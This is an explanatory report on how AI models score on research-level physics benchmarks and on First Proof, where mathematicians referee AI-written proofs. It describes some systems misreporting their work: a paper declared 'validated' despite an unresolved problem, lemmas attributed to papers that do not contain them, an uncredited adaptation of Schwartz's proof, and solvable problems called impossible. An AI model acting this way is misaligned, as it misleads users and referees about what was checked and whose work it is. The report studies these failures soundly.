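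Both studies used questions with a fixed set of answers, where two models can agree on a wrong one partly by chance. Models may share more or fewer errors when looking for flaws in a physics paper, which is a different task. The choice of checker also matters. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) measures how often two models give the same wrong answer to difficult science questions, out of all the cases where at least one is wrong. It finds fewer shared failures between models that seem to have come from more different processes. It is therefore sensible to use models from several companies, as Hsu did, but their errors still won't be independent.

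Whether a model catches an error like this depends on its instructions as well as on the model. A checker that goes through a derivation line by line can approve every step of Hsu's condition, because the error lies in what the condition is supposed to show. Physics agents that check their own work and models that look for mistakes in proofs can have the same limitation. Oppenheim exposed the problem by applying the criterion to linear Hamiltonians, which should pass any test for harmful nonlinearity. Without knowing the answer in advance, Hsu could have asked a model to find a linear theory that fails the test, or a nonlinear theory already known to be bad that passes it. Hsu's paper already contained an example of the second kind, Weinberg's term.

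## How often models answer specialist physics questions correctly

Hsu's paper shows that several models can miss the same mistake, but a single case can't show how often they get specialist physics wrong. Three studies from autumn 2026 measured success rates. The best model solved 98% of the problems in one study and succeeded 27% of the time in another. Both studies tested the same leading models, so the difference comes mostly from what the researchers asked the models to do.

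### Fifty unpublished calculations

In October, *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested five agents on 50 problems from current research, in fields from bacterial viruses to black holes. Physicists supplied the problems from their own specialities. Most took a calculation from one of their recent papers and changed it so that the published answer no longer applied. A leading expert would typically need about a day or less to solve one. Chandra and colleagues call these "turn-the-crank" problems because known methods are enough to solve them. They left out important open questions but kept problems that AI could already solve, since they wanted a fair sample of difficult calculations rather than problems chosen to make AI fail.

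Every problem but one has a numerical answer that is hard to guess. When the natural answer was a formula, the researchers fixed the values of the quantities in it. For example, one physicist had asked for the rate at which axions, a hypothetical kind of particle, turn into light inside a material. The final version gives the axion's mass and speed, the material's refractive index and other values, so that the answer is a number.

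Each agent attempted every problem once with web search and once without, and could run code both times.

| Model | Solved with search (of 50) | Solved without search (of 50) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

GPT-6 Astra's attempts with search cost about $2.30 each. No single physicist could have matched its score, because nobody has the background to attempt more than a fraction of the problems.

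These scores come from a single run, so they are uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for 49 out of 50 is roughly 90% to nearly 100%, so Astra might get as many as one in ten problems of this kind wrong. Its three extra correct answers with search could also be luck. Some of the physicists used AI tools to work out their solutions, so Chandra and colleagues can't rule out that a few answers leaked to the companies that train the models.

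Search made surprisingly little difference, given that many of the problems depend on formulas from specialist papers. Astra and Opus even solved one offline whose notation a person could not understand without reading the paper it comes from. They had evidently memorised a good deal of the physics literature during training.

### The Page time of a black string

One of the 50 problems is to calculate the Page time of a black string in a four-dimensional spacetime that ends on two surfaces called branes. A black string is a black hole stretched out along one direction of space. Physicists study such models to learn how the entropy of a black hole's surroundings changes with time, and they calculate the entropy from the area of a surface in the spacetime. One candidate surface passes through the black string's horizon to the other side and grows with time, while the other ends on a brane and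 keeps the same area. The smaller area determines the entropy, so the entropy rises until the two areas are equal, which happens at the Page time, and then levels off.

An earlier paper does this calculation in five dimensions. To solve the new problem, a physicist would find that paper, rewrite its equations for four dimensions and solve them on a computer. The equations break down at the ends of the range, so the program has to start slightly inside it, using an approximation. It then tries a starting slope and adjusts it until the solution reaches the right value at the other end. Suvrat Raju, who worked on both the earlier paper and the benchmark, needed about a day to do this.

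Astra and Opus got the right answer with and without search, and the other three models failed both times. With search, Gemini and GLM used formulas from the earlier paper but didn't adapt them, so they were still working in five dimensions. Without search, Gemini, GLM and DeepSeek measured the lengths of shortest curves instead of areas. That method would have been right in a three-dimensional spacetime, where the "surface" is a curve.

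Chandra and colleagues say an expert would have found such errors obvious. A non-expert would have seen a plausible number and perhaps a reference to a real and highly relevant paper.

Search caused Opus to make a mistake on a different problem, about particles carried along by a pair of vortices. Opus found a related paper and used its starting conditions instead of those given in the question. It did not make this mistake without search. GLM scored better without search because of an ordinary sign error. With search, it made the error early in a set of four linked problems, which made all four answers wrong.

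### When the expert was wrong

With search, Astra failed only one problem, which no other model solved either. The task was to find a differential equation that would produce a given curve. The intended equation contains fractional derivatives, which generalise ordinary ones, and a term that depends on the curve's value one unit of time earlier. Few people would expect either when asked for a "differential equation", and Chandra and colleagues concede that the question might seem unfair.

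Without search, Astra failed three more problems and wrongly declared two of them impossible. A statement that a problem can't be solved can be wrong like any other claim, though people tend to read it as a sign of caution.

Astra at first appeared to have made several other mistakes. When the physicists who set those problems rechecked their own solutions, they found subtle errors, and the corrected solutions agreed with Astra's. When Astra had access to search, every disagreement over a number ended this way. This is strong evidence of Astra's ability, since the physicists were specialists who had chosen the problems themselves.

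The rechecking started from disagreements between Astra and the expert, so it would not have caught a mistake that both had made. They are unlikely to have arrived at the same wrong decimal by accident, but they could both have relied on the same faulty formula in the literature.

### Right answers that score zero

Earlier physics benchmarks had made the models look much worse. More than 50 physicists wrote the questions for CritPt, a benchmark meant to resemble a capable graduate student's first research project. In late 2025 The Decoder reported that Gemini 3 Pro Preview had scored 9.1% on it, and concluded that the top models were far from autonomous scientists. GPT-5.6 Sol, a 2026 model, still scored only 32.3%.

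Physicists who used the models in their work had a better opinion of them than the benchmark scores suggested. In September 2026, Ansari, Sun and colleagues, based mainly at Yale, investigated this discrepancy in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* They had physicists go through six benchmarks to find out why answers had been marked wrong.

A question from the benchmark PHYBench shows how a correct answer can score zero. Three identical balls, each of weight P, touch one another on a smooth surface, with a rope around them at the height of their centres. A fourth ball of the same weight rests on top. The task is to find the tension T in the rope.

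The top ball pushes each of the three balls below it outwards with a force of P/(3√2). At each of these balls the rope leaves in two directions 60° apart, so its tension T pulls the ball inwards with a force of √3 T. These forces balance, which gives T = P/(3√6), or about 0.136P, and this was GPT-5.6 Sol's answer.

PHYBench's grading program gave no credit to the answer P/(3√6), even though it equals the reference solution, √6P/18. Multiplying the top and bottom of P/(3√6) by √6 gives √6P/18, and both are about 0.136P. The program compares how two formulas are written, by estimating how much editing would turn one into the other.

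In other cases the reference solution was wrong. The answer to one physics question in Humanity's Last Exam, a large collection of expert-level questions, is the ratio of 1 − cos θ for two angles between stars. The reference solution is −√2, but this ratio cannot be negative because a cosine is never greater than 1. GPT-5.6 Sol correctly answered 2 − √2, about 0.59.

Some questions could not be answered. In one, the model had to choose which of three times an electron took to reach a detector, but the question gave no distance or speed. The model replied that there was not enough information to tell, and was marked wrong because the reference answer was 33 nanoseconds.

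A question can also fail to say which convention it uses. One CritPt question asks for the lowest energy of a certain magnetic system without giving the formula for the energy. Physicists write that formula with either Pauli matrices or spin operators, which are half as large. Each term multiplies two of them, so the two conventions give energies that differ by a factor of four. The reviewer fixed the question by adding the formula.

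On four of the benchmarks, the reviewers examined 250 answers that the graders had rejected. They blamed the question or its reference solution for 143 of the rejections, the grader for 95 and the model for only 12.

### How far to trust the corrected scores

Ansari and colleagues corrected or removed the flawed questions, replaced the graders and retested the models. These are GPT-5.6 Sol's average scores over repeated attempts.

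| Benchmark | Original score | Corrected score | Questions before | Questions after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 26.5% | 90.2% | 100 | 87 |
| PRISM-Physics | 13.0% | 94.6% | 100 | 74 |
| UGPhysics | 83.0% | 92.1% | 100 | 82 |
| HLE-Physics (from Humanity's Last Exam) | 47.3% | 78.7% | 202 | 116 |
| CMT-Benchmark | 61.0% | 87.2% | 50 | 49 |
| CritPt | 32.3% | 87.5% | 70 | 54 |

The corrected scores cover different sets of questions from the original scores, which matters most for HLE-Physics. The team removed 86 of the benchmark's 202 questions, and GPT-5.6 Sol had failed all 86 in a separate run. The original score of 47.3% is about 95 correct answers out of 202, and 95 out of the remaining 116 would be 82%. Removing the questions is therefore enough to explain the whole rise, even if the model did no better on the rest.

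Removing those 86 questions was right if they were flawed, but reviewers had to judge whether they were. Two reviewers examined 84 of the rejected HLE-Physics answers and disagreed about 24. In 13 of these, one reviewer blamed the question and the other blamed the model. A third reviewer then decided. The reviewers had also seen an AI's preliminary assessment, which may have influenced them.

On HLE-Physics and the three benchmarks above it in the table, the reviewers checked only rejected answers. They could find correct answers that had been marked wrong, but would have missed any wrong answer that was accepted because it matched an incorrect reference solution.

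CMT-Benchmark, which covers the theory of solids and liquids, provides stronger evidence. Specialists reviewed all 50 questions and kept 49, and the grader stayed the same before and after the review. However, the specialists changed the wording or the reference solution of 29 questions.

CritPt's makers keep its reference solutions secret, so the reviewers worked out their own for the 56 questions they had the expertise to answer. Marked against these solutions, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 82.6% on the questions as originally worded. Even if it had failed the other 14, it would have scored 66% on the full set, twice the published figure. Either the official marking counts many correct answers as wrong, or many of the reviewers' solutions are wrong. Only one reviewer worked on each question, with AI tools allowed, so a reviewer and the model could have made the same mistake. But Anthropic separately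 had experts correct 31 of CritPt's questions, and its model Claude Fable 5.1 then scored 88.4%, so the official marking is more likely to be wrong.

### What GPT-5.6 Sol still got wrong

After the corrections, there were 45 questions that GPT-5.6 Sol answered correctly at most once in four attempts. Ansari and colleagues found a few recurring mistakes in its answers to these questions, and most had little to do with gaps in its knowledge of physics.

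Sometimes the model answered a slightly different question. One problem was to add up three diagrams' symmetry factors, the numbers that correct for double counting. In all four attempts the model found the right factors, 48, 16 and 128, but gave 1/48 + 1/16 + 1/128 instead of their sum, 192. Physicists usually divide by these factors, which may be why the model added the reciprocals.

In other cases it ignored a possibility that the question allowed. For example, it accepted a claim that a material is superconducting, although the question included the case in which electrons can't move between atoms. It also used correct results where they didn't apply. When asked about a projectile that explodes in flight, in all four attempts it used the motion of the centre of mass to calculate where a fragment would land. That method requires the positions of all the fragments at the same moment, but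 they may land at different times.

The model repeated these errors, so asking it again would not have exposed them. Someone could have caught the error about symmetry factors by rereading the question, even without knowing what a symmetry factor is. Noticing the projectile error requires some knowledge of physics.

### Whole research projects

*FrontierPhysics* (You, Ke and colleagues, November 2026) tested agents on research projects, which don't start with a question that has a numerical answer attached. Forty-two physicists turned their own research into 56 tasks. The original projects had taken about 270 days on average. An agent got a brief like one a supervisor might write at the start of a project, and had up to ten hours to choose methods, do the work and submit both numerical results and a paper.

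In one brief, the agent has to find the laser frequency at which a long row of strontium atoms, controlled by the laser, switches from a disordered pattern to an ordered one. It can take measurements on a simulated apparatus that holds only three atoms, so it has to build an accurate model from those measurements, simulate longer rows and work out what would happen in a very long one. The agent also has to find a method in the literature itself. GPT-6 Astra failed all three times. It took more measurements than a real experiment would allow, didn't calibrate the apparatus and mishandled the effect of the row's two ends.

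Each model attempted every task three times, making 168 attempts per model. To pass, an attempt had to satisfy fixed tests of its numbers, and its paper had to meet every criterion that the task's author considered essential. GPT-5.6 Sol judged the papers. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with 46 passes (27.4%). GPT-6 Astra was second with 23.2%, but the gap is too small to be a clear difference. Opus got all the numbers right in 77 attempts, but in 31 of those its paper failed at least one essential criterion.

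The standard was strict and the marking imperfect. The physicists supplied their own papers for comparison in 33 tasks, and in three of these the paper failed an essential criterion. Results also depended on which model did the marking. In an earlier round of attempts by Claude Opus 5.5, Opus passed eight of its own attempts that GPT-5.6 Sol failed, while GPT-5.6 Sol passed only one that Opus failed.

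To find out why agents failed, You et al. had physicists read the records of all 168 attempts by GPT-6 Astra, run at a slightly lower effort setting. Nine attempts had failed unfairly, and correcting these raised the passes from 25 to 34. The percentages below are shares of the 143 attempts that originally failed, and a failure can have more than one cause.

| Cause of failure | Share of failed attempts |
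|---|---|
| Reasoning not rigorous enough | 48% |
| Poor physical intuition | 34% |
| Important papers missed or misused | 27% |
| Instructions missed or misunderstood | 26% |

Plain mistakes in physics were less common. Poor intuition often meant failing to see what mattered in practice, such as the main source of error in an experiment. Lack of rigour included writing programs that worked only in favourable cases. One cosmology task was to write a program that measures a characteristic distance in the pattern of galaxies. In all three attempts, Astra's program reported a precise distance even for data that contained no such pattern.

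### Circular self-verification

You et al. use the term "circular self-verification" for a check that depends on the same wrong assumption as the result. Suppose someone believes that a mile is 1.5 kilometres and converts 10 miles to 15 kilometres. To check, they divide 15 by 1.5 and get 10 again. Any conversion factor would pass this check, so it can't reveal that the right one is about 1.6.

In one quantum computing task, Astra did not use the circuit model that the brief required, and its checks relied on the same assumptions as its calculation. In a chemical physics task, it checked some results with the same model that had produced them. In a task about how polymers scatter radiation, it kept an incorrect rule about a sign and adjusted other quantities to compensate. The conclusion of its paper described the result as validated, although an appendix recorded the unresolved problem.

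According to Hugging Face's *physics-intern*, an April 2026 description of a physics agent, theoretical physics is difficult for agents because they get no reliable feedback. Faulty code crashes or fails a test, but a wrong derivation can look as tidy as a right one. A separate checker helps only if it tests the assumption, and none of Hsu's checkers did.

A check is useful only if it can fail. The person with the wrong conversion factor could look up a distance in both units. A physicist can try a new method on a case with a known answer, as Oppenheim did with Hsu's criterion, or run a program on data in which it should find nothing. When a chatbot says it has verified an answer, it helps to ask what result would have shown the answer to be wrong.

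### What a well-posed question leaves out

TheoPhysEval and FrontierPhysics tested five of the same models, with nearly the same settings. The table compares these models' success rates on the 50 calculations (with search) and on the research projects.

| Model | Calculations | Research projects |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 98% | 23.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 92% | 27.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 68% | 0% |
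| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 54% | 3.6% |
| GLM 5.3 | 42% | 4.2% |

GPT-5.6 Sol shows the same gap, with 87.5% on the corrected CritPt questions and 7.1% on the projects.

Part of the gap arises because a project passes only if everything essential is right, whereas a calculation has only one answer to get right. If a project had 30 requirements and an agent had an independent 95% chance of meeting each one, it would pass only 21% of the time. But random slips can't explain the whole gap, because Astra consistently failed some projects. At its highest setting, it failed 39 projects all three times and passed nine all three times.

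The larger part is the work of making a question well posed. Chandra and colleagues point out that a concrete calculation comes late in physics research. Someone must first have a theory, ask a worthwhile question about it and turn that question into a calculation that can be done. Whoever writes a benchmark question has done all of this and knows that an answer exists. They should also have settled the assumptions and conventions, though the energy question with its missing factor of four shows that this doesn't always happen. In a research project, the agent must make these choices, and one bad choice can spoil everything that follows. Ansari and colleagues tried agents on several open problems in theoretical physics, where nobody had done all of this work, and did not fully solve any of them.

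The high scores also measure only final answers, so a model could reach the right number by faulty reasoning. This is probably uncommon because the numbers are so hard to guess, and Chandra and colleagues found that Astra's intermediate steps were often right too. First Proof, a test in which mathematicians referee complete proofs, is a better guide to how well models write arguments that have to convince other people.

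The best models now nearly always answer correctly when someone asks for, say, the tension in a rope or an integral with every value specified. Many of the questions people argue over, such as "Is this paper correct?" and "Does my theory make sense?", leave the assumptions open, as a project brief does, and may have a false premise. The TheoPhysEval problems all had solutions, so Astra's score of 98% doesn't measure how often it would produce an answer to a problem that has none. FrontierPhysics is closer to these questions, but it is a harsher test than an ordinary conversation, in which the user can object or supply something the model has missed.

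A user can sometimes turn a vague question into a well-posed one. The models that Oppenheim asked to review Hsu's paper missed its flaw, but models are much better at calculations, such as checking whether a particular linear Hamiltonian satisfies the paper's equation. A physicist still had to recognize that this calculation would expose the flaw.

Accuracy also depends on which model a person uses. Chandra and colleagues ran Astra as an agent at its highest effort setting, with up to eight hours for most problems. In *GPT-6 Astra*, its announcement of the model, OpenAI promised access to Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise subscribers and did not mention ChatGPT's free version, which Karagila used in January. Even with search and code, Gemini 3.8 Flash got about a third of the 50 calculations wrong, and GLM 5.3 got more than half wrong.

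## First Proof, where mathematicians referee proofs written by AI

Most of the physics scores came from comparing a final answer with a reference solution. Nobody can mark a proof that way, because two correct proofs of the same theorem may have hardly a line in common. A bare answer to a true-or-false question shows very little, because a guess would be right half the time.

First Proof is a series of tests in which AI systems try to write proofs and mathematicians referee the whole argument. The mathematicians contribute questions from their own research that they have answered but not published. The organisers ran batches in February, June and October 2026. The tests cover only the last stage of research, after someone has found the right question and the concepts to state it in.

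### February: ten questions and no referees

In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) published ten questions from fields such as algebraic topology and numerical linear algebra. They had a proof of each, about five pages long or less, that had never appeared on the internet. Most were lemmas, or intermediate steps in larger projects. One concerns a network in which each node has a number, and each link contributes the squared difference between the numbers at its two ends. The question is whether there is always a fairly large set of nodes whose internal links contribute at most a chosen fraction of the total, whatever the numbers are.

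The organisers had first tried about 20 candidate questions on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1 Pro and later GPT-5.2 Pro. They dropped any question for which a model found an existing answer they hadn't known about. The best public systems struggled with many of the questions. The organisers gave each model only one attempt at a question, with no follow-up, and expected that a longer exchange would have produced better answers.

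Anyone could then attempt the ten questions for about a week before the organisers released their own proofs on 13 February. Nobody formally graded the attempts or checked how much people had helped the models. OpenAI attempted all ten with an unreleased model and at first believed that its proof for problem 2, in representation theory, was probably correct. After comments from the organisers and analysis by other mathematicians, the company concluded that the proof was wrong. It still gave at least five of the others a high chance of being correct, but this was its own assessment, and it had already misjudged problem 2.

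### June: 39 solutions and 30 referees

For the second batch, the organisers ran the systems themselves, so that no one could help the AI, and recruited 30 specialists as referees. Nature called this batch the first test to combine research-level questions, problems absent from the training data and formal grading by mathematicians. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports results for four systems. Three were harnesses, programs that call a model many times to plan, write and check a solution. The fourth was ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which answered each question from a single prompt.

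| System | Main model | Passed | Failed | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 6 | 3 | $3,186 |
| UCLA Moonshot Harness | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 | 5 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 | 5 | $117 |
| Momus (Princeton) | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 1 | 9 | about $1,014 |

ProofCouncil has only nine results because errors in OpenAI's service stopped it from producing a solution to problem 6. Momus's developers reported that a technical fault corrupted parts of its run, so its score may understate what it can do.

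The organisers gave the solutions animal names to hide which system had written them, and two or three referees read each one. The referees rated five solutions essentially flawless and asked for minor revisions to 12, and both verdicts counted as a pass. A mathematical error counted as minor if the referee trusted any mathematician who knew the field to repair it without a second review. The referees asked for major revisions to another three solutions and rejected the remaining 19. Seven of the ten problems had at least one passing solution.

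Some of the successes were impressive. On problem 5, about a randomly disturbed equation, ProofCouncil took a different route from the human proof and proved a somewhat stronger intermediate result. Problem 7 asked whether a certain geometric object is contractible, meaning that it can shrink continuously to a point. The mathematicians who devised the problem had spent two or three hours trying to prove that the object had a property required for contractibility before they found a counterexample. All four systems correctly answered that the object need not be contractible. The question's wording didn't favor either answer, unlike the false theorems in BrokenMath. Even with neutral wording, Momus tried to prove the wrong answer on problems 1 and 8.

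### A proof that relied on an unproved lemma

A reader can follow Problem 3 without specialist knowledge. It involves some coins that each land heads with probability p. Each coin has a weight, and the weights add up to 1. The score is the total weight of the coins that land heads, so on average it equals p. For which values of p is the chance of scoring at least p itself at least p, however many coins there are and whatever their weights?

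Small cases rule out many values. With two coins of weight 1/2 and p between 1/2 and 1, a score of at least p requires two heads. The chance of that is p², which is less than p. With three coins of weight 1/3 and p between 1/3 and 1/2, a score of at least p requires at least two heads, which has probability 3p² − 2p³. At p = 0.4, for example, this is 0.352, which is also less than p. The value p = 1/2 works because either the heads or the tails must weigh at least half, and the two are equally likely to do so. That leaves the values up to 1/3, apart from the trivial case p = 1.

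Aleksa Milojević and Benny Sudakov, who contributed the problem, could prove the inequality only for p up to 10⁻⁴⁶. They did so by connecting it to the Manickam–Miklós–Singhi conjecture, which concerns how many small groups of numbers must have a non-negative sum when the whole collection does. The conjecture is almost 40 years old and only partly proved. Milojević and Sudakov suspect that proving the inequality for every p up to 1/3 would be about as hard as proving the full conjecture. ProofCouncil did not make this connection, but it proved the inequality for p = 1/k, where k is any positive whole number, and for p = 2/k when k is at least 6. The referees passed this partial answer and judged its mathematics new.

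ChatGPT 5.5 Pro claimed a proof for the whole range from 0 to 1/3. The proof depended on two lemmas. One compared coins of unequal weight with coins of equal weight, and the other gave a lower bound on how often equally weighted coins reach their average. The rest of the argument was short, and the referees thought it was correct given the lemmas. ChatGPT did not prove either lemma but cited published work for both. The cited sources do not contain the lemmas, and ChatGPT did not explain how they might follow from those sources.

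The referees noticed that the comparison lemma would become a form of Csóka's conjecture with a slight change, allowing equality where ChatGPT had a strict inequality. That conjecture is also open, and probably at least as hard as the one Milojević and Sudakov had used. So almost all the difficulty of the problem was in this lemma, for which ChatGPT gave a citation.

The UCLA harness, which uses the same model, relied on a similar pair of lemmas and also attributed them to papers that don't seem to contain them. The referees constructed a counterexample to its version of the comparison lemma. Someone who asked both systems might have taken their agreement as confirmation.

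### How the hardest step goes missing

Abouzaid and colleagues repeatedly saw the systems write out routine steps in meticulous detail and pass over the hardest one, either by calling it standard or by citing a paper that did not prove it. On problem 8, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro covered the easy material at length but gave only a vague paragraph for the main justification. It wrote that standard arguments were enough, which they were not, and cited several important works in the field that were irrelevant to the claim.

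On problem 4, in geometry, it stated a "Quoted Theorem" that was practically identical to what it had to prove. It attributed this theorem to Proposition 9.1 of a real paper by Larry Guth, who had set the problem, but the paper has no such statement.

ChatGPT's error on problem 5 was harder to see. The question was whether a system that changes at random has at most one invariant distribution, a set of probabilities that stays the same over time. ChatGPT needed a property to hold from every starting point, but the theorem it cited gives the property only from *almost* every starting point, as measured by an invariant distribution already found.

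A simple example shows why the missing word matters. Suppose that frogs hop about in two ponds and never cross between them. One invariant distribution has all the frogs in the first pond. It gives the second pond probability zero, so a statement about almost every starting point can be true even if it is false throughout the second pond. But the second pond has its own invariant distribution, and a proof of uniqueness has to rule out that possibility. ChatGPT had called this property the "key point" of the argument. The organisers commented that a non-expert would find the error hard to isolate.

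Correct proofs also took a lot of work to check. Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences quotes Mohammed Abouzaid as saying that a main finding of the June batch was "how hard it is to check these solutions". One referee found a flawless solution to problem 6 difficult to read line by line because its technical steps were so interleaved and unmotivated. None of the solutions to problems 2 and 7 had diagrams, which mathematicians in those fields would expect. Other solutions proved facts that no mathematician would bother to prove. Referees normally look for errors where the author has had to work hardest, but the amount of detail in these proofs was a poor guide to which parts were hard.

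Some systems did flag their incomplete proofs. ProofCouncil presented its answer to problem 4 as only a partial solution, and the UCLA harness noted the gap in its attempt at problem 5. The referees mention no such warning in their summaries of the four ChatGPT 5.5 Pro solutions they rejected. The prompt, which OpenAI supplied, may be partly responsible, since it included the instruction to "not return until a complete proof is achieved".

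### Arguments without credit

A solution could pass with very bad references, because the organisers told referees not to rate a correct and comprehensible proof below "minor revisions" on those grounds. The referees found missing or wrong references in more than half of the 39 solutions.

Problem 2 was the worst case of uncredited borrowing. Richard Schwartz had recently proved that a smooth paper Möbius band, a strip with a half twist and its ends joined, must be more than √3 times as long as it is wide. For First Proof he posed a version made of flat triangles that stretch in certain ways, so that nobody could simply quote his theorem. Three systems solved it by translating his proof to this version. ProofCouncil followed his paper line by line in places and used his terms "T-patterns" and "bends" and his labels B, T, D and H, but never cited him. The UCLA harness cited two older authors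 but not Schwartz. Abouzaid and colleagues write that a person who submitted such work would have faced a charge of plagiarism.

Besides giving credit, the citation helps keep readers from mistaking an adaptation for a major discovery. Schwartz took about four years to solve the original problem, but he estimated that a good graduate student who knew his solution could do the new version fairly quickly. The citation also lets readers check the new proof against one that experts have already accepted, which is much easier than checking it from scratch.

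### October: a wrong proof can lose points

In June a wrong proof and a blank page both earned nothing, so a system lost nothing by submitting whatever it had. In October the organisers introduced negative scores, which First Proof (2026) announced were meant to encourage systems to give no answer rather than an incorrect one. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the scoring. Correctness was scored from −1 to 1 and averaged over the referees, with 0 for a blank and 0.5 or more needed to pass.

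The table combines these results with the list of models in First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026).

| System | Models | Passed | Failed | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra and others | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Astra | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| Siege (Anthropic) | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

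Every problem was solved correctly by at least one system. GPT-6 Astra's run cost $36 and ProofCouncil's cost $1,888. A harness does not always help. MerLean used GPT-6 Astra and passed fewer problems than Astra alone. Humanize's Kimi K3, an open-weight model that anybody can download and run, made major errors in every proof it submitted. The referees thought Kimi K3 generally less capable than GPT-5.2 Pro, the leading model of December 2025.

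The new rule changes when it makes sense to submit a proof, just as the error penalties that Kalai and colleagues analysed change when it makes sense to guess. If a correct proof scores 1, a wrong one −1 and a blank 0, submitting raises the expected score only when the proof is more likely to be right than wrong.

Counting only passes hides the benefit of declining. Siege had three passes to MerLean's four, but if every pass scored 1 and every failure −1, Siege would total 3 − 2 = 1 and MerLean 4 − 6 = −2. The real totals will differ because referees could also give scores in between. Even after declining half the problems, Siege was not especially reliable on the rest. Three of its five submissions passed (60%), while GPT-6 Astra attempted every problem and passed 70%. With so few problems, the difference could easily be chance.

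A wrong proof always takes work to check. The October batch took about 30 experts two days. They could skip the five problems Siege left blank, but they had to read each confident wrong proof closely enough to find the gap. Someone who is sent a chatbot's proof in an argument has the same task, usually without the referees' training, while the sender loses nothing if the proof is wrong.

Citations and writing had improved less than the mathematics. Only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions had adequate citations, compared with seven of ProofCouncil's. Referees scored the writing separately, and even ProofCouncil received negative average scores on a third of its solutions.

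### Why the batches don't add up to one score

GPT-5.5 Pro passed five problems in June and GPT-6 Astra passed seven in October. Combining these results into "12 out of 20" would describe neither model, and the problems and the criterion for success also changed between rounds. The limit on the length of the human proof rose from about five pages in February to eight in June and 12 in October. Success was determined by informal agreement in February, an editorial verdict in June and an average score in October.

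Even comparing one system across two batches needs care. First Proof says that ProofCouncil answered two more problems correctly in October than in June, but its passes rose by three, from six in the June report to nine in October. The gain is two only if ProofCouncil gets credit in June for problem 6, which the organisers thought it would plausibly have solved without the technical fault. The system also ran on newer models in October.

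The scores also don't measure how often a model would prove an ordinary research lemma. Before the June batch, contributors tried their problems on several models, including versions of GPT-5.5, and none solved any of the ten problems in the test. This makes the set harder for AI than a random sample of lemmas. But every problem was already known to have a fairly short proof, which a mathematician working on an open question can't count on.

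### Models as referees

Using another model as the referee could save a lot of expert time. Jiang and colleagues, whose UCLA group also built the Moonshot harness, tried this with GPT-5.6 Sol on the June problems. In one experiment, each copy of the model reviewed the intermediate results it had written, following the instructions a separate reviewer would normally get. The copies rejected three of 831 results. A fresh copy then reviewed 206 of the accepted results and rejected 20, about 10%.

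The 206 were not a random sample, so the true rate could be higher or lower, and some of the fresh copy's rejections could have been wrong. Still, the difference is large for a single model. The second review also reduced the number of problems the system appeared to have solved from seven to six.

A later version of the UCLA system, called Ansatz, recorded solutions to nine of the October problems, the same nine that ProofCouncil passed. But a model marked Ansatz's proofs as complete, and no expert has graded them, so Jiang and colleagues say the two counts are not comparable.

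*SnapJudge* (2026) describes a more direct test, in which GPT-5.6 Sol judged proofs from papers that had been submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, and then withdrawn. Human reviewers had pointed out a flaw in some of the proofs and described others as correct. The model gave each proof a severity score from 0, for no problem, to 10. A randomly chosen flawed proof gets a higher score than a randomly chosen correct one with probability 0.81, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

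That is useful for deciding which of many proofs to read first. It is much less useful for judging a single proof, because in about one pair in five the model does not rate the flawed proof as worse. The reviewers may also have missed errors in some of the "sound" proofs, in which case the model is more accurate than the figure indicates.

The instructions in this test address the problem Karagila met when ChatGPT insisted there was a mistake in a step that wasn't in the paper. GPT-5.6 Sol had to quote the faulty passage word for word and state what was wrong with it. Before objecting that an assumption was missing, it had to consider whether the assumption was established elsewhere, and it had to support any severe score with evidence that someone could check. These rules make an invented objection easy to expose, but they can't reveal a gap the model missed.

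## What a computer check of a proof settles

About 30 experts took two days to referee the October batch of First Proof. With a formal proof, a computer does the line-by-line checking, and two releases of AI mathematics in autumn 2026 show how much difference this makes.

On 6 October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 problems. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew the three because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 others, repairing some proofs and correcting some statements.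 Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, told Retraction Watch he suspected people would find more errors.

About 45% of the 722 AI math manuscripts OpenAI released came with Lean code. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts, none of which had code. Those three are less than 1% of the roughly 400 without code, but they reflect only errors that someone noticed within a day, so the true error rate could be much higher. Chen (2026) notes in *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors* that OpenAI had warned that results without a formal proof might contain errors.

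On 20 November Levent Alpöge, who had announced the Jacobian counterexample in July, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and limits how far the number of primes up to a given size can stray from its expected value. Written versions of the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), so Alpöge released only the Lean code, about 17 million lines. Lean's community certified the proof as correct the next day. Around the same time, Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis that Alessandro Masullo had written in ordinary prose. Within hours, readers using AI models reported problems in it.

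### How Lean checks a proof

A theorem in Lean has a statement and a proof, separated by the symbol `:=`. Here is a short one:

```
theorem double_even (n : ℕ) : ∃ k : ℕ, n + n = 2 * k :=
  ⟨n, (two_mul n).symm⟩
```

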